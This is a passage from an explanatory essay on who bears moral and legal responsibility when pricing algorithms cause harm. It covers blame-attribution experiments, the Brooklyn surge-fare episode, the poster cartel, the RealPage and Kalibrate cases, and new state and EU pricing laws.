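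The case for a responsibility gap is strongest before 2020, and for combinations of programs that are each harmless alone. If the platform and its rival had both tested their systems carefully, neither would be to blame for the first $26 fares. That excuse ends once one of them has had a reasonable chance to notice that fares have risen without a rise in costs.

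## Whom people blame when an algorithm does harm

There may be nobody riders can fairly blame for the first $26 fares, but many will blame somebody anyway. Experiments can show whether customers are less angry with a firm when software makes its decisions, but not whether their blame is fair.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that people will blame the algorithm more and the firm less. A rider who hears that "the algorithm" set her fare may get angry at the algorithm, which can't refund her, rather than at the firm. If so, agency laundering benefits the firm.

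The other prediction is that blame moves down to the nearest worker, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone buckles to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at night, let the plane stall and never recovered. They did make mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and they then had to do it in an emergency.

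In the surge case, the driver is the nearest worker. He can't change the $48 fare, but he is the only person in the business the rider meets, and she can give him a one-star rating.

Both predictions assume that blame moves from one party to another. People might instead blame the machine and still blame the firm as much as before.

### When a machine sets the price

Chen, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *The impact of differential pricing subject on consumer behavior*, asked 284 people in China to imagine paying $4,999 for a phone. They then learned that another regular customer had bought the same model in the same shop that day for $4,799. About half read that "pricing robots" set the shop's prices, and the rest that experienced marketers did. They rated what they would do next on a scale from 1 to 7:

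| Intention | Robots set the price | Marketers set the price |
|---|---|---|
| Complain | 5.34 | 5.67 |
| Switch to another shop | 5.48 | 5.99 |
| Buy there again | 2.87 | 2.43 |
| Recommend the shop | 2.65 | 2.23 |

The shop with robots did better on every measure, but by half a point at most, and most customers of either shop would still have complained. When people knew that the company could control how prices were set, they reacted worse to the AI than to the marketers. Chen and colleagues suggest that customers then see the AI as a tool the company uses to exploit them. The questions were about intentions, not blame, so some people may have reacted less harshly because they thought the robot's price was an accident.

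People's reactions also depend on the kind of pricing. Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024), in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, studied prices that vary with a buyer's age, gender or race. According to a summary by USC Marshall, people found such prices fairer when an algorithm set them, partly because they felt less personally judged. The preference disappeared for prices that vary over time, as surge fares do. This suggests that blaming the algorithm would do little to help the platform defend the $48 fare. It might help more if the app had charged the rider $48 and her neighbour $35 because of their ages.

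Firms may also lose the benefit if they make the software seem human. *Let your algorithm shine* (2023), a study of hospitality and tourism, found that customers who had paid more reacted less negatively when told that an algorithm had set the price, but only if the algorithm was not very human-like. CUHK Business School describes an experiment in which people booked a hotel room by live chat and then learned that the hotel had offered the same room for less. They reacted less negatively when a robot had served them than when the service came from a human manager named Sam or an algorithm also named Sam and depicted as a woman.

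The abstract of *Thumbs Up of Down* reports eleven studies of decisions such as accepting or rejecting an application. Customers reacted less positively to a favorable decision when it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but the difference was smaller for unfavorable decisions. People find it easy to attribute a rejection to something outside themselves, whether a person or an algorithm decides. A firm that automates such decisions may therefore lose some goodwill among the customers it accepts without keeping much more among those it rejects.

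### Bail, hiring and hospitals

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked people directly about blame, using real cases from Broward County, Florida, where software had scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In one experiment, 200 Americans evaluated an adviser whose recommendation a judge had followed, and in the other, 194 evaluated whoever made the bail decision. Each person read eight cases, four with a human in the role and four with an AI program, and rated statements about eight senses of responsibility.

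People blamed the AI and the humans about equally, though blame was among the lowest-rated senses of responsibility for both. They assigned the humans more responsibility for the task itself, such as protecting defendants' rights, and praised human decision-makers more than AI ones. They agreed most that advisers and decision-makers, whether human or AI, should justify their actions. But they didn't rate the court or the software's vendor, so the study can't show whether the AI drew blame away from either.

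The later experiments by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, included those parties. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a junior software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. In the second and third, with 406 and 538 people, a hospital's AI system classed Taylor as a non-critical patient. She waited eight hours, and then either got medication or died. The system gave no explanation, an ordinary one, or a discriminatory one, such as "because the patient is a woman". Participants rated blame from 0 to 6. These are the averages from the third experiment:

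| What participants read | AI system | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| Ordinary explanation | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| Discriminatory explanation | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |
| Patient received medication | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| Patient died | 3.54 | 4.47 | 5.17 |

People blamed the hospital, which had deployed the system, most in every row. A discriminatory explanation mainly increased blame for the developer. The patient's death increased blame about equally for the hospital and the AI system, and less for the developer. Lima and colleagues think the developer and hospital may have differed because developers control how a system's decisions are explained, while users control where to rely on it. If the same pattern holds for surge pricing, people might blame a vendor more for an unfair formula and the platform more for riders who could not escape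 the flood.

Participants disagreed most about the machine. Some wrote that software can't be to blame and gave it almost no blame. Those who thought it could be blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. Compared with other participants, they also blamed the developer slightly more and the hospital or company no less. This counts against the idea that blaming the machine makes people blame its makers less, but the evidence is only correlational because participants weren't assigned their views about machines.

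However, every version of Taylor's story involved an AI system. Participants might have blamed the hospital either more or less if a nurse had made the same mistake. Lima and colleagues cite other work in which people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, which gives some support to the idea that participants would have blamed the hospital more for a nurse's mistake.

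In the three experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people never blamed property that can act on its own more than they blamed its owner. They judged the property and its owner together, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. The paper also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers in similar accidents.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing the crumple zone. In the study, 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents for a human reviewer. In another, it drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change. In a third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before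 confirming the result. Across these versions, participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 7, while their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

The reviewer's rating fell when he had less to do, which suggests that people don't always blame the nearest human, but it stayed close to the middle of the scale even when he had little left to do. The versions differed in several ways at once, and nobody rated the institution or the developer. Participants also read exactly how much the reviewer could do. After a real accident, the public may hear about the operator's mistake long before it hears how little control he had. News coverage could therefore still turn an operator into a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure he had little control over, even if this doesn't happen in an experiment.

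### The Brooklyn subway shooting

On 12 April 2022, a gunman opened fire on a subway train in Brooklyn, and 29 people were hurt. With trains disrupted, Uber and Lyft fares rose as much as fivefold. In *Towards the Socio-Algorithmic Construction of Fairness*, Dolata and Schwabe (2023) analysed the argument that followed in 56 news articles and 2,043 posts on Twitter and Reddit.

The most widely discussed complaints appeared between 10:22 and 11:04. At 12:18, an Uber spokesperson said that the company had capped prices across the city and would work to refund "unintended charges". Lyft said at 13:54 that it had suspended its higher prices in the area and would adjust some fares.

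Dolata and Schwabe found 418 statements that gave reasons for or against the surge. People called it justified in 218 of these and unjustified in 193, and the other seven were mixed. The most common arguments concerned supply and demand. People defended the surge on those grounds in 88 statements and replied in 76 that such logic fails in a crisis. In 69 statements, people excused the surge because an algorithm had acted automatically, and typically added that nobody had chosen to exploit the victims. In 42, including one that said "'Computer says so' is not an excuse for profiteering," they answered that people control the algorithm, so the companies and developers were responsible.

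The first prediction therefore holds for a sizeable minority. Neither company had publicly blamed its algorithm, although the word "unintended" came close. Members of the public blamed the algorithms unprompted. Other people still pressed the companies, which promised refunds within hours.

This evidence gives little support to the second prediction. Dolata and Schwabe identified twelve kinds of argument, none of which involved blaming the drivers. In 57 statements, people defended the surge pricing as a way to attract drivers or pay them for the danger. In 30, they objected that drivers gained too little or that the higher fares tempted them into danger.

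Commenters also disagreed about whether the companies could have done better. In seventeen statements, commenters said it was too hard to program an algorithm for such events, and in another seventeen they said it was feasible. One person suggested that the software alert an employee to any unexpected surge so that the employee could approve or reject it. Kirsten Martin asks something similar of designers, and how quickly Uber capped its fares suggests that the idea was practical.

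The counts are a rough guide to public opinion because only one person coded the posts, and people who post about fares may not be typical riders. The researchers added some replies and related posts by hand, but the search itself found only posts that named Uber or Lyft. It would have missed many posts that blamed "the algorithm" without naming a company.

### Explanations that shift blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that the explanations a system produces after making a decision can misdirect blame. One danger is that a system that gives reasons appears to act on reasons, and so appears to deserve blame.

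An explanation can also make the person who receives it seem to have been in control. A common kind describes what would have changed the result, such as a higher income for a loan applicant. This is meant to help people contest decisions or do better next time. But observers may conclude that the applicant should have acted differently, even if she had no way of raising her income or the explanation describes the system's workings badly. Lima and colleagues add that designers choose what an explanation reveals, so they could use one to make a scapegoat of the algorithm or the customer.

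In the surge case, the app could show the rider the message "This trip cost $20 forty minutes ago." That may be true and even useful on an ordinary Friday. During the flood, the message would imply that she paid $48 because she left too late, and it would omit the missing cap.

Experiments have tested only part of this argument. When Lima and colleagues pooled the three experiments in their 2023 study, they found that an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the AI system, its developer or its user. This is evidence against the first danger, at least for one-sentence explanations. An earlier study by Kim and Hinds, which they cite, found that people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake.

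The 2023 experiments did not test whether people shift blame onto the person affected. Nobody rated how much Taylor was to blame, and the explanations did not tell her what she could have done differently. A direct test would compare how much people blame the rider when they see the $48 fare with and without the message about leaving earlier. In the Brooklyn posts, some people held riders responsible without any such message. One argued that Uber owed no refund to riders who had seen the price and agreed to it.

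### Whether public judgement should guide responsibility

These findings suggest that firms gain a little by blaming the algorithm when customers pay different prices and don't think about who controls the software, and gain less or nothing when the control is obvious. That gives firms a reason to hide their control, but being blamed less doesn't make them less responsible. If every participant had blamed only the hospital's AI system, the hospital would still have chosen to use it. Dolata and Schwabe, citing Verbeek, conclude that technologies as well as people share moral responsibility for the Brooklyn surge, but their data show what people said about the surge, which can't establish that conclusion.

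There are still reasons to consider public judgement. Lima and colleagues warn that rules which ignore it may become a "law in the books" that the people subject to it don't recognise, and that a backlash could slow the adoption of useful systems. They also mention the view that a society should openly debate the trade-offs in dividing responsibility for AI, which is hard to do while ignoring what its members think. Some philosophers go further and treat blame as a social practice, in which how people respond to a wrong partly determines who or what it is fitting to blame.

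However, these judgements depend heavily on how the algorithm is presented. In the hotel experiment, giving an algorithm a woman's name and picture changed how people reacted to it, and the firm that wants to avoid blame usually chooses such details. People can also assign duties to a party that can't fulfil them. In the bail study, they rated an AI program's duty to compensate victims about as highly as a human's, though both ratings were low. Lima and colleagues note that the program has no assets to pay with. There may also be no single public view to follow, since the Brooklyn commenters split almost evenly.

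Public judgement seems most useful for setting standards in advance. Residents can say how much they would pay in an emergency, and whether they would accept longer waits in return for a cap on fares. They are much less able to judge who was at fault for a particular fare, because that depends on facts such as whether a manager saw the flood warning and who had authority to lower the multiplier.

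## Who is liable for automated prices in law

Courts and regulators can learn things the public can't, because they can search offices and make firms hand over emails, contracts and code. When they investigate automated prices, they mostly look for an agreement between competitors. Liability has therefore depended more on who agreed to what than on who wrote the software.

### The poster cartel

In the clearest case, people made the agreement and software only carried it out. Trod and GB eye both sold posters of pop stars on Amazon's UK website. GB eye also supplied Trod, and the two made a deal after Trod complained that its supplier was undercutting it. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, found an internal GB eye email about the plan to "put prices up and share the sales," quoted in its *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*.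 Each company set its repricing software not to undercut the other unless a third seller was cheaper than both. They stayed in contact to deal with problems in the software.

According to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames*, the agreement lasted at least from March 2011 to July 2015. Trod admitted it and accepted a fine of £163,371. GB eye, which had reported the cartel, was not fined. Daniel Aston, Trod's managing director, undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years. The CMA did not investigate Amazon, which had no part in the cartel.

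American prosecutors also charged individuals. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* announced in 2015 that David Topkins, who had worked for a seller of posters and framed art, would plead guilty and pay $20,000. He and his co-conspirators had written code that instructed pricing software to follow their agreement. Aston was a fugitive until Spanish police arrested him in 2018. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* reports that he pleaded guilty in January 2019 and received credit for time already spent in custody.

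Those involved admitted to the cartel, so little about it is still only alleged. Topkins was not liable simply for writing code, since a programmer may lawfully write the same instruction, "match that seller's price", for a shop that has no pricing agreement with anyone. Nobody accused the repricing software's suppliers of wrongdoing, but the CMA warned that a supplier could break the law by helping clients carry out a price-fixing agreement.

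### Why price-fixing law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The CMA's *Online seller admits breaking competition law* explains that the British prohibition covers "agreements and concerted practices" between businesses. A firm that decides alone to charge a high price breaks neither rule, even if its rival independently does the same. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

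A judge can't easily forbid firms from keeping prices high by watching each other, partly because firms also need to watch each other to compete. A petrol station that cuts its price after seeing the price fall across the road is doing what competition law is meant to encourage. But if both owners expect the other to match any cut at once, neither gains by cutting, and prices stay high.

A court would also have difficulty choosing a remedy. If it found the two ride-hailing apps' $26 fares unlawful, it could order the companies to ignore each other's fares, which would be bad for riders, or to charge whatever fare the judge thought competitive, which would make the court a price regulator. An agreement is easier to remedy because a court can prohibit it.

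Under EU law, a concerted practice can exist without an explicit agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had capped travel agents' online discounts at 3 per cent and sent them a message about the cap. The court held that judges could presume that agents who knew of the message had taken part, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting publicly or reporting it. An agent that stayed silent could therefore be liable, but only because the operator had told the agents about the cap.

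Programs that learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices send no such message. If the two apps' separate systems settle on $26, nobody has agreed to anything, so neither company is liable for price-fixing. That seems right as long as the managers have no way of knowing, but they still aren't liable for price-fixing if they find out and keep the higher fare.

### RealPage and the landlords

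Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier without speaking to one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and it is hard to prove that the competitors agreed to anything beyond buying the same product. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against guests who had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip for licensing the same pricing software. By then the guests no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court held that the separate licences did not by themselves restrain trade.

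RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, faced a stronger accusation because its software used landlords' confidential data. The federal government and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the data included new leases, renewal offers and forecasts of occupancy. The government made three accusations:

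- RealPage and the landlords agreed to share this information and use it to set rents.
- They agreed to use the software to align their prices. Both sides allegedly knew that this was its purpose and spoke of a rising tide that raises all ships.
- RealPage monopolised the market for such software, or tried to, because rivals without the same data could not keep up. This claim, unlike the first two, does not require an agreement.

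Some of the alleged conduct was the developer's own. Two of RealPage's products contained "guardrails", rules that overrode the ordinary model in ways that tended to raise rents. The government also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software. However, each agreement was between RealPage and a single landlord.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). Its software may generally no longer use confidential data from competing properties when it recommends a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. A monitor will check on the company for three years. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

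Other terms deal with who decides the rent. RealPage may not impede landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and landlords who accept recommendations automatically must each set their own conditions for doing so. Limits on rent changes must be symmetrical, so software that lets a rent rise by at most 5 per cent at a time can't stop it from falling by as much. Kirsten Martin would probably approve, since she wants designs that let people overrule the software. But these terms protect landlords' independence from one another, so a landlord who independently decides to charge a desperate tenant as much as possible does not violate them.

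Most of the money has come from the landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a federal court had approved the settlement of the renters' class action. Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals* says the deals resolve claims against landlords. One landlord, LivCor, separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

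This division makes some sense, because the landlords collected the rents and only RealPage could change the software for everyone. Still, if the allegations are true, the federal settlement treated the developer leniently. RealPage had written the guardrails and earned licence fees from every landlord who used them.

The settlements do not prove the allegations, and some claims against RealPage itself are unresolved. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argued the federal deal did not end their own claims. Washington, DC, is also suing, but a judge has cancelled the trial planned for March 2027, and Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* gives no new date.

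### Kalibrate and California's petrol stations

On 22 June 2026 three California drivers filed a proposed class action against Kalibrate, whose software sets petrol prices, and against companies that sell petrol in the state, including Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons. It is one of the first cases under a new California law on shared pricing algorithms, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026).

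In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the drivers' lawyer, Economides, accuses the petrol companies of giving Kalibrate confidential data on costs and sales volumes and letting its software set their prices. He alleges that Kalibrate had an agreement with each company, and that the companies also had an agreement among themselves, each knowing that its competitors were doing the same.

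Much of the evidence comes from Kalibrate's marketing. Kalibrate told customers that it was "critical to avoid a race to the bottom" and warned that a price cut could start a downward spiral for everyone in the market. Its software had a button for starting or following a "restoration", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. Having labelled the button this way, Kalibrate can hardly claim that it did not foresee this use. But a station can legally follow a rival's price rise if it decides to do so alone, so the button is weaker evidence of an agreement than the poster sellers' emails.

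The companies could override the software. Economides replies that they rarely did, citing Kalibrate's boast that customers let it make up to 90 per cent of their pricing decisions. The option to override makes the companies more morally responsible for the prices they left alone, but it may help them in the lawsuit, since they can argue that each made its own decisions.

The choice of defendants shows how many parties can be involved when a developer's software sets a price. Many stations are franchises, and Economides sues the companies behind the brands, alleging that they controlled whether franchisees adopted the software. He also reserves places for up to ten unnamed companies, because Kalibrate keeps most of its customers' identities secret. No individuals, including station managers, are defendants.

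These are all still allegations. Rico (2026), in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, reported that Kalibrate and the retailers had not responded to requests for comment. Walmart said it was reviewing the complaint, and BP declined to comment, according to Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*.

The estimated overcharge is the weakest part of the complaint. Economides puts it at about 6 cents a gallon on average, and up to 30 cents where many stations use the software, by applying a study of German stations to California. That study, presumably the one by Assad and colleagues, gives a reason to investigate Kalibrate, but it can't show how much Californians overpaid. He also mentions direct evidence from a single site, an Albertsons station whose prices rose by 3 to 4 cents after it adopted the software.

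### New laws on pricing algorithms

Legislators have begun to write rules for pricing software, and they place the burden on different parties:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 325 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers and deployers |
| New York State, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | In force since November 2025 | Deployers must give notice, and buyers must decide what to do about it |
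| Maryland, pricing ban | In force by October 2026 | Deployers |
| New York City, Power Act | Proposed | Deployers, whom consumers could sue |
| European Union, Product Liability Directive | Applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Mainly developers |

California's law applies to any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The California Energy Commission's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to companies in the petrol market, quotes the law's ban, which applies to people who "use or distribute" such an algorithm. The word "distribute" extends the ban to the vendor as well as the firms that charge the prices.

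Sharing an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or if somebody coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price, so the ban is narrower than some news reports suggest. But the law makes it easier to bring a case. Plaintiffs in California state courts need only describe facts that make an agreement plausible, without having to rule out that the firms acted independently.

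The ride-hailing companies would still escape liability for the $26 fare. If each has built its own learning system, they share no algorithm. If both rent the same system from one vendor, they probably do share one, but someone must still show an agreement or coercion. Two honest merchants who ask the same language model for prices, and show it each other's prices, might also be using a common algorithm without knowing it. Requiring an agreement protects them, which seems fair, but it equally protects a firm that has guessed what the model is doing and likes the result.

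New York's law relies on informed consumers. A firm that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Retailers sued, arguing that the notice violated their freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

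The $48 surge fare would not need the notice, because the app sets it using no personal data beyond the details of the trip. If the app charged the rider $48 and her neighbour $35 because of their past trips, she would see the notice but not her neighbour's fare. She would know that the firm had used her personal data, but not which data it had used or whether this had raised her fare.

Maryland has gone beyond requiring disclosure. In January 2026, Governor Wes Moore proposed banning grocers from using shoppers' personal data to charge them more. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reported in October that Maryland's ban was in force and that two dozen states were considering further measures. A ban protects even shoppers who never read notices, and it makes the grocer responsible for knowing what its software does with their data.

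The proposed Power Act in New York City would let individuals sue businesses over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which could include some uses of pricing technology. *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits*, an analysis by Skadden lawyers in Law360, describes the act's passage as uncertain. A right to sue is more useful to consumers than a right to complain, but few people would go to court over $28, so enforcement would probably depend on class actions or on lawyers willing to take small cases.

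The European directive comes closest to holding developers liable as such. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It would help a patient injured by a machine like the Therac-25, but not a rider overcharged by an app. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

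### How much liability a platform should carry

Economists have pointed out that making a platform pay more for harm can make somebody else less careful, so the harm may not become rarer. *Platform liability, product safety and optimal pricing*, a preliminary draft by Dawid, Kashefi and Muehlheusser (2025), studies this problem, with ride-hailing as its main example.

In the model, a platform sets the fare and pays drivers a fixed amount per trip. Drivers decide how safe their cars are, which the platform can't control directly. When an accident happens, the law splits the cost between platform and driver regardless of fault, and the passenger gets full compensation.

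An invented example shows how splitting liability between driver and platform affects safety. Suppose repairing a car's brakes costs a driver $300 a year and reduces the expected cost of accidents by 20 cents a trip. If he makes 2,000 trips a year and bears all the liability, the repair saves him $400, so he pays for it. If the platform bears half, the repair saves him only $200, and he puts it off. But if the platform cuts fares and the extra demand raises his trips to 3,000, his half of the saving is $300, which just covers the repair. The platform can therefore make its drivers more careful by charging passengers less.

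The platform cuts fares only when its share of the liability is neither small nor very large. With a small share, it has little to gain from fewer accidents, so it charges the fare that maximises its revenue. With a very large share, it charges that same high fare because drivers have so little at stake that no price cut it could afford would make them careful.

Dawid and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes best for society if the platform bears no liability, for example when safety is so expensive that drivers would not provide it under any split. Otherwise, the platform should bear the largest share at which it would still cut fares enough to keep drivers careful, because that share requires the biggest cut. In the example, a platform that bears 60 per cent leaves the driver with 8 cents a trip, so he needs 3,750 trips to justify the repair, and the platform must cut fares further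 to attract the extra passengers.

The argument is about accidents and does not directly apply to the $48 fare. A driver can help prevent accidents by repairing his brakes, but he can't make the fare fairer, so making him pay part of the refund would not prevent any overcharges. The model therefore gives no reason to shift part of the platform's liability to him.

A similar trade-off can arise between the platform and its software vendor. The vendor can test the formula on simulated floods, and the platform can watch its fares, but making either one pay every refund would give the other less reason to take care. Some sharing of liability seems sensible, especially if one party might be unable to pay. Dawid and colleagues cite work by Hua and Spier that favours sharing liability in such circumstances, though it concerns platforms and the sellers of harmful products.

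American courts have also moved towards holding platforms liable. They long held that Amazon was not liable for defective goods from other sellers on its site, because it was not the seller. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon liable for a battery that had exploded, calling the company "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise". A ride-hailing platform that sets its own fares is more closely involved in the price than Amazon was in making the battery.

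### Where legal and moral responsibility come apart

Trod and GB eye made the same promise to each other and kept it for over four years. Trod paid £163,371 and GB eye paid nothing, because regulators offer immunity to get cartel members to report each other. Many cartels would otherwise stay secret, which is a good reason for the law to treat the two firms differently. GB eye deserves some credit for coming forward, but that didn't give its customers any less reason to blame it for the years before.

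Price-fixing law does not apply to the managers who left the surge multiplier uncapped, because they made no agreement with a competitor. They might still be liable under laws against raising prices in emergencies. In California, once officials declare an emergency, sellers of many goods and services, including transportation, generally may not raise prices by more than 10 per cent, which would limit the $20 fare to $22. A seller may charge more if it can prove that its costs rose, so the platform would cite the driver's $36. If the flood came before officials declared an emergency, the rider would have no claim under this limit, even though the managers would be just as negligent.

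The need for an agreement can even favour the stronger party. The forty drivers who logged off together to create a false shortage had an agreement. If they are independent contractors, as ride-hailing companies usually say, American antitrust law could treat them as competitors who fixed a price. But two large companies whose software had settled on $26 could keep the extra money for as long as they liked if their managers never discussed it. The drivers behaved badly, but they hardly seem more to blame than managers who knowingly overcharge a whole city.

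Settlements also separate liability from blame. Antitrust defendants who lose at trial in the United States can owe three times the damage, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Even a landlord with a good defence may therefore prefer to settle, so paying doesn't show that it did wrong. The renters get money sooner, but the landlord's managers don't have to explain at trial what they knew about the software.
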